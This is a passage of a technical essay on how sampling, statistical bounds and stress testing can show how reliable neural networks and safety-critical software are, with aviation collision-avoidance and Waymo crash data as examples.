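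Zakrzewski expected regulators to resist the method, because software verification had traditionally aimed at certainty. The patent application argues that the reference model is only an approximation of the aircraft, so some statistical uncertainty remains even after a perfect grid test. It also compares an occasional wrong output to sensor noise, which engineers already assess statistically. The comparison is imperfect because sensor noise changes from one reading to the next, while a network with fixed weights gives the same wrong output every time the same input occurs.

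### What the bound assumes

**Independent draws.** Readings from a single flight are not independent tests. At ten readings a second, 46,050 readings cover only 77 minutes, and each is almost the same as the one before. If the fault appears only in icing conditions and the flight met no ice, all 46,050 passes provide little more evidence than one. Software can also make tests dependent. If four computers start their random number generators from the same seed, all four run the same 11,500 or so tests, and the real bound is 4 in 10,000. Zakrzewski suggests having one processor generate all the points and the others evaluate them.

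Inputs in service depend on each other too, which matters when engineers convert a failure probability per input into one per hour. Suppose a network runs ten times a second and the system fails only after three wrong outputs in a row. If successive inputs were independent, a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per input would give one system failure in a billion hours. (The patent application gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ because its failure probability per execution is wrong by a factor of ten.) But an input that has entered a faulty region is likely to stay there for the next few readings, so three failures in a row are much more common than they would be with independent inputs.

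The bound holds only for the distribution the tests were drawn from. If no input is more than *c* times as likely in service as in testing, the failure probability in service is at most *c* times the bound. This factor can be very large. If ten inputs are spread evenly over their full ranges in testing, but over only half of each range in service, *c* is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A bound of 1 in 10,000 then becomes about 1 in 10.

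The bound on the failure rate assumes that the person or program judging each output recognizes every failure. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles. Systematic errors are worse. If engineers compare the network with the same flawed simulation that produced its training data, the network can reproduce the flaw and pass every test, so the results give no bound on failures of that type.

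**A frozen network.** The test results apply only to the function that was tested. Retraining changes that function, and rounding the weights to fit a smaller processor can change it too. If engineers can show that the change makes acceptable outputs unacceptable on at most a fraction *η* of inputs, the bound rises from *ε* to *ε* + *η*. Otherwise they have to test again.

**The network needs fresh tests after every repair.** If engineers retrain it on an input it failed and then rerun the same tests, a pass shows little, because the network may have learned only those inputs. In the extreme case, it could memorise the correct answers to all 46,050 tests and fail on every other input.

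New random tests solve that problem, but the more networks engineers try, the more likely it is that an unreliable one passes. If they try twenty networks that each fail on exactly 1 in 10,000 inputs, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one passes its own fresh set of 46,050 tests. They can keep the overall confidence at 99 per cent by dividing *δ* by twenty, which raises the number of tests per network to about 76,000.

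### From counting failures to bounding outputs

Zakrzewski suggests that if a test fails, engineers may choose wider limits that include the largest error seen. For a single limit, the rule still works even when engineers set the limit after looking at the results. Samuel Wilks developed the theory of such limits, called tolerance limits, in 1942.

Suppose engineers run *N* random tests and take the largest output as their limit. More than a fraction *ε* of all inputs can produce outputs above this limit only if all *N* samples missed the highest *ε* of the output distribution, which happens with probability (1 − *ε*)ᴺ. This is the same expression as before, so 46,050 samples also give 99 per cent confidence that at least 99.99 per cent of inputs produce outputs within the limit, whatever the shape of the output distribution.

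An interval from the smallest to the largest sample needs more tests, because inputs can fall outside it at either end. The confidence that it contains at least a fraction *R* of inputs is 1 − *NR*ᴺ⁻¹ + (*N* − 1)*R*ᴺ. For *R* = 0.9999 and 99 per cent confidence, that takes about 66,400 samples, the same as a test plan that allows one failure.

**Scenario optimisation** extends this idea to limits with several adjustable parts, such as the centre and radius of a safe zone. Engineers find the smallest zone that contains every sampled output. If the problem is convex, meaning roughly that any local best solution is also the best overall, then

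*N* ≥ (1/Δ) · (e/(e − 1)) · (ln(1/*β*) + *n*)

samples are enough to show, with confidence 1 − *β*, that a new output falls outside the zone with probability at most Δ. Here *n* is the number of adjustable parts.

The **Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality** bounds the gap between the fraction of sampled outputs below a limit and the true probability, for every possible limit at once. The chance that this gap exceeds *ε* anywhere is at most 2e^(−2*Nε*²), so engineers need *N* = ln(2/*β*) / (2*ε*²) samples to keep that chance to at most *β*. They can then choose any limit after seeing the data. *N* grows with 1/*ε*², as it does with Hoeffding's inequality.

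*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python tool that offers both methods. The tool measures each output's distance from the edge of the safe set, counting distances inside as negative, which reduces any specification to a single number. If the network fails the specification, the tool calculates how much larger the safe set would have to be for the network to pass.

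Their first example is a small ReLU network whose random inputs occasionally take enormous values. They required the output to stay within 20,000 of the origin with probability 99.9 per cent. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the DKW method needed 3,800,452 samples and the scenario method 12,510. Both showed that the network met the requirement. But 6,905 samples are enough, because with one adjustable number the solution is the largest sampled value, so Wilks's rule applies.

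Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues then shrank the safe zone as far as each method allowed. The DKW method reduced the radius to about 767 and the scenario method to about 16,221, but the DKW radius has a weaker guarantee. It contains 99.9 per cent of the samples, and the inequality allows the true probability to be 0.1 percentage points lower, so it proves only 99.8 per cent. To prove 99.9 per cent with these settings, they would have needed a radius that contained every sample, as the scenario method's does.

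The second example tested whether an image classifier still recognised a handwritten 7 after random noise had changed its pixels. The requirement was 99 per cent, and the tool reported that the classifier did not meet it. Under the scenario method, a single misread image is enough for this result, so the samples failed to prove 99 per cent, but the true figure may still be that high.

The third example was a simulated Cessna that steered along a runway using a network called TaxiNet, which estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. The aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline, and Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues required a 90 per cent probability that it would be within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres of taxiing. They added noise to the images and ran 381 simulations over two hours. The aircraft did not meet the requirement. The scenario method, which needed 126 runs,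 gave a limit of 2.25 metres from the centreline. The DKW method gave 1.9 metres, but with the tool's chosen error of 0.1, this limit is proved for only 80 per cent of runs.

**Conformal prediction**, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, needs fewer samples because its guarantee is weaker. Engineers collect *N* results, sort them, and use the result at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the limit. The next result stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − *α*. The proof uses only the ranking. If all orders of the *N* + 1 results are equally likely, the new one is the largest with probability 1/(*N* + 1).

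Nine taxiing runs would therefore be enough for a 90 per cent limit, but the 90 per cent is an average over all possible sets of nine runs. For any one set, there is a 39 per cent chance that the aircraft will exceed the limit in more than a tenth of future runs. Reducing that chance to 0.1 per cent takes 66 runs. The average suits a system that regularly recalculates its limits from new data. When one set of tests fixes the limits for a whole fleet, engineers need to know how likely that set is to give a limit that the aircraft will exceed too often.

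### Sampling inside a formal verifier

Many formal verifiers calculate guaranteed limits on each neuron's value and use them to bound the network's output. These limits are often too wide for the verifier to prove a property that is true. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) describes a method, PT-LiRPA, that instead runs random inputs through the network, records the smallest and largest value at each neuron, and passes these to the verifier as the limits.

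They illustrate it with a network of four hidden neurons whose true output range is −33 to 18.9. A standard verifier gives a range of −42 to 24.3. The outputs from ten thousand random inputs span −32.8 to 18.8, slightly too narrow at both ends. The combined method gives −34.4 to 24.2, which contains the true range and is tighter than the verifier's result.

The first guarantee comes from Wilks's tolerance limits. With a chosen confidence, the final bounds are valid for at least a fraction *R* of the inputs. Since the sampled limits could be wrong at any neuron, each of the *m* neurons gets only a share of the permitted error, and needs

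ln(1 − *ψ*^(1/*m*)) / ln(1 − (1 − *R*)/*m*)

samples, where *ψ* is the overall confidence. For *R* = 0.999, 99 per cent confidence and four neurons, this comes to about 24,000 samples each, more than the 10,000 in the example. The formula also applies the rule for one limit to an interval with two ends. For a single neuron, it calls for 4,603 samples at these settings, which give a confidence of about 94 per cent for the whole interval.

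Marzari and colleagues also want a guarantee for every input in the region. A Lipschitz constant can provide one, but the number of samples needed then grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, as it does for a grid. They instead use extreme value theory, which uses the gaps between the most extreme samples to estimate how far the true minimum or maximum lies beyond them. They widen each neuron's limits by this amount.

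This step assumes a particular shape for the distribution's tail, and the result behind it holds only as the number of samples grows without limit. A narrow fault that no sample has hit leaves the gaps unchanged, so the estimate does not reflect it. In the four-neuron example, the widened sample range still stopped at 18.83, slightly below the true maximum of 18.89. The "99 per cent confidence" in the experiments therefore depends on the assumption as well as the samples.

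The experiments used 350,000 samples. Marzari and colleagues measured the largest change to an image's pixels for which each method could still certify the classification, averaged over ten images per network. PT-LiRPA certified changes 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as those certified by CROWN, an early verifier of this type. It also certified larger changes than two other probabilistic methods on six of seven networks, in one case 3.3 times as large. On the seventh, one of those methods, randomised smoothing, certified larger changes than PT-LiRPA.

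They then added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, and ran it on problems from the verification competition. On 45 ACAS Xu networks, it gave the same answers as the unmodified verifier, in 16 seconds instead of 26. On two sets of image problems, the unmodified verifier left 8 of 96 undecided. With PT-LiRPA, it classified all eight as safe and took less than a third of the time. These eight results are the most useful but also the hardest to check, because the unmodified verifier gave no answers to compare them with.

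### Measuring how much of the input space is unsafe

Formal verification usually gives a yes-or-no answer, so a network that violates a specification at a single point gets the same result as one that violates it across half of its inputs. The counting version of verification instead measures the share of the input region that is unsafe, which equals the failure probability when inputs are uniformly distributed.

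Marzari, Corsi and colleagues describe an exact method for computing the volume of the safe inputs in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. A formal verifier checks whether a box of inputs is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If it is neither, the method cuts the box in half and checks each half. It then adds up the volumes of the safe boxes. The method can need a huge number of boxes, and even checking one box is a hard problem.

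Earlier work had proved the counting problem #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can do this in general. Listing the safe regions is at least as hard as the counting problem, because anyone with a complete list could add up their volumes.

Their approximation, ε-ProVe, replaces the verifier with random samples. It draws 3,500 points in a box and labels the box safe if all of them are safe, or unsafe if all of them are unsafe. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box in half and samples again, until the boxes reach a minimum size. This applies the zero-failure rule to each box separately. For up to 10,000 boxes, Marzari and colleagues can say with 99.9 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of any "safe" box is unsafe.

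On two small networks with two inputs, ε-ProVe labelled 78.5 and 43.7 per cent of the region safe. The exact method gave 79.1 and 44.5 per cent but took over three hours for each network, compared with less than half a second for ε-ProVe. On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe found 2,462 safe boxes covering 97.5 per cent of the region in 27 seconds. A million ordinary random samples gave a safe share of 99.25 per cent in 0.6 seconds. Ordinary sampling is therefore the better choice when engineers only want to know the safe share. ε-ProVe's boxes also show where the network is safe, which helps if engineers plan to retrain it or restrict its use.

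A second guarantee is that the safe boxes cover most of the truly safe region, but it applies only if the smallest box takes up more than a fraction 1 − *R* of the whole region. With *R* = 0.995, a box in two dimensions has to span at least 7 per cent of each input's range. With the 22 inputs of the robot navigation networks in the same experiments, it would have to span 79 per cent, so ε-ProVe could not cut the region even once. For these larger networks, the evidence that the boxes miss little of the safe region comes from comparison with ordinary sampling. For one of them, ε-ProVe labelled 64.7 per cent of the region safe, while a million samples gave an estimate of 67.6 per cent.

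For small networks, engineers can calculate the failure probability without sampling. A ReLU network divides its inputs into flat-sided regions, and its output is a linear function within each one. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) integrates the input distribution over these regions to get guaranteed upper and lower limits on the probability of any output. The limits need no confidence level, but they require a known input distribution on a bounded domain. In tests on three small datasets, estimates from large random samples fell outside the guaranteed limits in places. The number of regions can grow as fast as wⁿᴸ, where w is the width of the largest layer, n is the number of inputs and L is the number of layers. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, that is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

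## Can testing demonstrate one failure in a billion hours?

Zakrzewski's six-hour test would bound a network's failure probability per input, but the aviation limit is per flight hour, and a controller that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 36,000 inputs in an hour. Engineers also have to test the complete system, which often can't run faster than real time.

### Where the target comes from

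Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an FAA circular in which the target is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. They justify this target by calculating the risk across a fleet. A thousand airliners that each fly about nine hours a day accumulate 10⁸ hours in 30 years. A critical system that fails catastrophically at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 10 per cent chance of doing so somewhere in the fleet during that time. An airliner has many such systems, and if a hundred of them each only just met the target, the fleet would suffer about ten catastrophic failures.

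Targets differ between industries. Some railway equipment has a limit of 10⁻¹² per hour. For a system that acts only in an emergency, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, the target is a probability of failure per demand. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes the main protection software at Sizewell B, an English nuclear power station. The software originally needed to achieve 10⁻⁴ per demand, but the experts who reviewed the evidence would accept only a claim of 10⁻³. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that 10⁻³ was enough.

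The FAA's limit excludes software faults. The committee behind DO-178B examined methods for estimating the probability of software errors, decided that none was trustworthy enough, and set no numerical requirement. Littlewood and Strigini object that if the limit comes from an analysis of accident risk, it has to cover every cause of accidents, including design faults.

### How long a direct test would take

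In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) took as their requirement a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times as strict as 10⁻⁹ per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate, a single copy on test would run for an average of 10/10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰ hours (1.14 million years), before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and they note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

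Proving the requirement takes longer than waiting for one failure. By the zero-failure rule, 99 per cent confidence requires 4.6 × 10¹⁰ hours of testing without a failure, which would take about 525 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli also convert the requirement into a failure probability per input. At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission has 360,000 inputs. If any wrong output counts as a system failure, the permitted probability per input is 10⁻⁹/360,000, or 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. This limit is strict enough even though successive inputs resemble one another, because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of each input's chance of failure.

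They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. The expected test time is

*RKT*/*P*

where *R* is the time needed to test one input, *K* is the number of inputs per hour in service, *T* is the length of the mission in hours and *P* is the permitted failure probability. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input an hour needs about 32 years, one with an input a day needs 16 months, and one with an input a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli don't expect this to help much. Designers can't slow down a flight controller to make it easier to test, and slow systems usually do more computation for each input. Someone, or some program, must also judge every output.

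Enough tests may also be feasible for a small neural network, because it runs much faster than real time. At a microsecond per input, the 1.7 × 10¹⁵ tests needed for 99 per cent confidence would take a thousand processors about 19 days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that the main doubts then concern the test software and the oracle, which is the person or program that judges the outputs.

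These doubts limit how low a failure probability testing can demonstrate, however many tests are run. Suppose a simulator leaves out situations that account for one in a million inputs in service, and the network fails in all of them. The network can pass any number of simulated tests and still fail once in a million inputs in service, which is hundreds of millions of times the permitted probability.

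### Where the numbers are within reach

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should still estimate software reliability where they can. In Ashmore's example, a system fails if part C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². Analysts who have no figure for the software often enter an absurdly low one, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the part to improve. But if the evidence justifies only 10⁻² for the software, the software and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, assuming independence. That is ten times the rate for C, so engineers should work on that pair first. An estimate within a factor of ten is good enough for such a decision.

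About 4.6 million tests without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is at most one in a million per demand, and Ashmore considers this practical for a lot of embedded software. For software that runs continuously, the same calculation requires 4.6 million failure-free hours, which Ashmore doubts anyone could achieve. This method can therefore support modest numerical claims, but it can't practically demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

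Ashmore's other approach is to test every input. The laboratory's equipment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core computer could test every combination of three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags, about 134 million, in under four hours. For software that monitors a machine and shuts it down in an emergency, testing every input that should trigger a shutdown may be enough, although engineers must also consider the risk of needless shutdowns.

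The same approach could work for a small network if the system rounds its inputs first. With 8 bits for each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs, there are about 10¹² combinations. At a million evaluations a second per core, 32 cores could test them all in around ten hours. However, 8 bits would round the bearing of the other aircraft to steps of 1.4 degrees. With 16 bits per input, the same test would take over a billion years.

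### Extrapolating from bugs already removed

Developers fix faults as they find them, so a program's failure rate usually falls during testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this fall and extends it to predict a rate too low to measure. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs that Nagel and Skrivan had tested. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first bug was fixed and 0.00077 after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the data implies that each repair divides the failure probability by about four.

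On that trend, the program would meet the requirement of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ once its developers had removed 23 bugs. Finding the last of these would take about 10¹⁴ tests, or 340,000 years at ten tests a second. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The trend would also have to continue through eleven powers of ten beyond the data, and it was uneven even within the data. One repair cut the failure probability by a factor of 41 and the next by a factor of only 1.2.

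Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns from testing in data from a command and control system. Total testing time increased almost twelvefold, but the system's estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. Testing tends to expose the faults that cause frequent failures first and leave those that rarely cause one. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in some 5,000 years of operation.

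### Redundant versions

Some designers have tried to reach very low failure rates by combining several less reliable programs. Separate teams write three versions from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input a second, that gives about 10⁻⁸ such failures per hour.

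In practice, the failures are not independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because different programmers make similar mistakes and because some inputs are hard for everyone. Networks trained on the same examples are also likely to fail together, because any gap in those examples affects all of them.

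To use a measured rate of joint failures between the versions, engineers would have to test for as long as they would to test the whole system, because the system can fail less than once in a billion hours only if joint failures are at least that rare.

### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini begin, as Zakrzewski did for single inputs, with an observer who considers every failure rate equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive another *t* hours is

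*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The system therefore has an even chance of running without a failure for as long as it already has. To have an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, it would need a billion hours of testing without a failure.

An observer with stronger prior beliefs needs less testing, but most of the confidence must then come from those beliefs. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, engineers want at least an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but they can test it for only a thousand. One set of prior beliefs that meets this target already puts the chance at 45.8 per cent before the test, and a thousand hours without a failure raises it to 50 per cent.

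Few engineers could justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two probabilities from them and assumes the worst case for everything else. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues published an early version of it in 2011.

Suppose the engineers can justify a probability *θ* that the system has no faults at all, and they want to show that its failure rate is at most *λ*. The remaining probability, 1 − *θ*, could belong to any failure rate. The worst case puts all of it just above *λ*, because a system that only just misses the target is the unacceptable system most likely to pass. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the system meets the target is therefore at least

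*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*λt*))

If the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and the prior probability that the system is free of faults is 90 per cent, a million hours without a failure raises that probability to only 90.009 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent takes 2.4 billion hours, so even this strong prior belief only roughly halves the 4.6 billion hours required under the zero-failure rule.

The method is more useful for predicting how long a system will keep working. Under the same 90 per cent prior, a system that has run for any length of time without a failure has at least a 97 per cent chance of running for as long again without one. The observer who began with no view would put that chance at 50 per cent. This prediction may help an operator decide whether to keep a fleet in service, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹.

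The results depend heavily on *θ*, and for many networks a high value would be indefensible. The ACAS Xu networks that Boniol and colleagues checked disagreed with the tables in at least 30 per cent of the cases where the table entry is a turn. If the specification is to reproduce the tables exactly, *θ* is zero for these networks. A mathematical proof could justify a high *θ* for a narrower property.

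A developer's record provides weaker support. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects and the observer began with no view, the expected chance of success in the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, or about 92 per cent. This estimate holds only if all ten systems are known to have been free of faults and the new project is similar to the old ones.

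Littlewood describes a design that makes better use of the belief that a system has no faults. A complex main system has a much simpler backup, as at Sizewell B, where hard-wired equipment backs up about 100,000 lines of code. Suppose tests show that the main system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and engineers accept a 1 per cent chance that the backup is faulty. Littlewood pessimistically assumes that a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does. The probability that both fail is then at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million per demand.

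The multiplication requires only that failures of the main system are independent of whether the backup has a fault, which is easier to believe than independence between the failures of two complex programs. The approach still needs a backup simple enough for engineers to trust completely, and many control tasks may not have one.

### How many miles would show that a driverless car is safe?

Fatal car crashes are much more common than catastrophic aircraft failures. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or about 270 deaths in a billion hours at an average of 25 miles an hour. Showing that driverless cars match human drivers should therefore be much easier than showing that an aircraft system meets its target.

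Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles needed to answer three questions with 95 per cent confidence:

| Question | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur? | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What is the rate, to within 20 per cent? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Is the rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20 per cent lower? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

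The first row uses the zero-failure rule. The third comes from the formula

*n* = *λ* · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*))²

where *H* is the human rate and *λ* is the driverless rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5 per cent, and the 0.842 limits the chance of missing a real improvement to 20 per cent. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and over 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe before their release.

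Companies have since collected miles by putting driverless cars into service. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million. The fleet therefore now covers about 200 million miles a year, nine times as many as RAND's hypothetical hundred cars.

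Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published reductions imply roughly these totals:

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Crashes in which any airbag opened | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

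These differences are too large to be chance. Even for serious crashes, of which there were only three, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is about nine, which would still be 85 per cent below the human figure.

A more serious worry is that the comparison is flawed. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, its cars would still have had about three-quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Empty cars could also distort the result, because they have no passengers to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. But this can't explain why Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians when human drivers would have had about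 93.

An independent study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles. It finds 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. The rate of all crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 per cent lower overall, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute also concluded that federal monitoring is too weak to track a large expansion of driverless cars, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026).

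The data therefore show that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the streets where they operate. They don't show how the cars would perform in snow, which is rare in these cities, or how they compare with humans on freeways, which the human figures exclude. They also don't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data for that comparison.

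The death rate also remains unsettled, because Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. Even if there had been no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles at 95 per cent confidence. A single death would raise it to 1.75. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. Zero deaths would therefore only just support the claim that Waymo's rate is lower, and with one death the data would no longer support it. The human rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, because it is a national figure that includes rural roads and freeways.

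Waymo may not need 11 billion miles, because that figure assumes its cars cause only 20 per cent fewer deaths than RAND's human rate. If they cause 80 per cent fewer, about 580 million miles would be enough. Over that distance, there is an 87 per cent chance of two deaths or fewer, which would put the upper confidence limit on Waymo's death rate below the human rate. At its current pace, Waymo would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027.

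### What an update does to the evidence

The calculation for 580 million miles assumes that the cars behave the same way throughout, but Waymo keeps releasing new software. Littlewood's cautious advice for safety-critical software is to treat a program as new after every repair and to count only the failure-free operation since then. A repair can add a fault worse than the one it removed, and nothing in the earlier record limits how much worse. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large systems, after a long history of repairs, another repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

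The effects of retraining a network are harder to contain than those of an ordinary software repair. A programmer can sometimes show that a change in one part of a program can't affect another part. Retraining can change every weight, which can alter the output for inputs unrelated to the original fault.

Under Littlewood's advice, a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year and gets new software every month would have about 17 million miles of evidence for each version. Human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes over that distance, by Waymo's estimate, while its own cars would have about 11. A month is therefore long enough to confirm that a new version still has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It is much too short for deaths, because a month without any would show only that the death rate is below 18 per 100 million miles, about 16 times RAND's human rate.

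Engineers who update a network can keep some of the evidence from testing the old one by running both on the same random inputs and looking for outputs that have become unacceptable. If they find none in 4.6 million inputs, they can say with 99 per cent confidence that the update has made the output unacceptable for fewer than one input in a million. That one in a million is added to the old bound on the failure rate, so the new bound can't be any lower than that without more comparisons. The comparison also has to use inputs that the new network would meet in service, which may differ from the old ones because a car that steers differently ends up in different situations.

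Waymo uses its crash data to check past performance, and a separate safety process to decide whether each new release is ready. Its crash record is therefore partly evidence of how well that process works. If twenty releases in a row had proved safe, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give an expected chance of 1/22, or about 5 per cent, that the next one is unsafe.

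## Can tests be steered towards rare failures?

Most of a good driverless car's miles are uneventful, and so are most random tests of it. In a simulator, engineers can choose the traffic, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers or pilots to concentrate on situations that are likely to go wrong.

Engineers steer tests either to find failures or to estimate how often they occur. Any failure they find is useful, however they found it, because they can study and fix it. Estimating the failure rate is harder because they have to correct for the steering, which makes failures more common in the tests. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues, covers the two tasks in separate chapters.

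### Searching for a counterexample

Falsification usually starts by replacing the pass-or-fail result of a test with a robustness score, which measures how far the system stayed from violating its specification. A negative score means a violation. The three-neuron network must keep its output *y* at or below 0.1, so its score is 0.1 − *y*. For two aircraft, the score could be their smallest separation minus the required separation. An optimiser then varies the inputs to push the score below zero. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) mentions a tool called S-TaLiRo that does this with general-purpose methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts an input with a higher score to avoid getting stuck.

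If engineers have the network's weights, they can use a gradient attack. Training computes how a small change to each weight would affect the error. A gradient attack applies the same calculation to the inputs while the weights stay fixed, which gives the direction in which the score falls fastest. The engineers change the inputs slightly in that direction, move any input that has left its permitted range back to the limit, and repeat. On image classifiers, such attacks find adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person would still classify them the same way but the network doesn't.

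A gradient attack hardly helps with the three-neuron network. The output is flat except for inputs between 4.2 and 4.8, so an attack that starts anywhere else has no slope to follow. An attack from a random start between 0 and 10 finds the fault 6 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a plain random test. Steering works only if the score gets worse as the inputs approach a failure.

In other systems, failures are too easy to find. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve across at the last moment, so a collision is almost always possible. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha object that falsification often returns exotic scenarios, which don't help engineers decide what to fix first.

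### The most likely path to a failure

Adaptive stress testing is a search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. It puts a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, in control of the disturbances in a simulator, such as gusts of wind or the actions of other pilots. The program receives

- a large fixed reward if the run ends in a failure;
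- a penalty equal to the miss distance if the run ends without one;
- log *p*(*x*) at every earlier step, where *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the disturbance *x* at that step.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total reward. The program uses the miss distance to tell which safe runs came close to failure. The reward for a failure has to be large enough, or a likely run that ends safely may score higher.

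Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X that replaces an older system called TCAS and tells pilots to climb or descend. The prototype was ordinary software rather than a neural network, but the method needs only a system's inputs and outputs. The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program. Lee and colleagues couldn't read or set its internal state, so they controlled the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same starting values, or seeds, recreates the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising moment and try a different continuation. The search favours sequences of seeds that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, adds a new seed, and completes the run at random.

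Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, running 2,000 iterations of the search on each. The search controlled how the pilots flew, except that they obeyed each advisory after a delay of three or five seconds. It found a near mid-air collision (the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of the 100 encounters. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then chose the pilots' actions to cause one, so the 18 per cent is not a failure probability.

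In one of these failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an advisory to climb. When the pilot responded, the other aircraft was already above, so climbing brought them closer together. The search also found 25 near collisions in 100 encounters with three aircraft. In some of them, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from the others, and the system issued them all advisories to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

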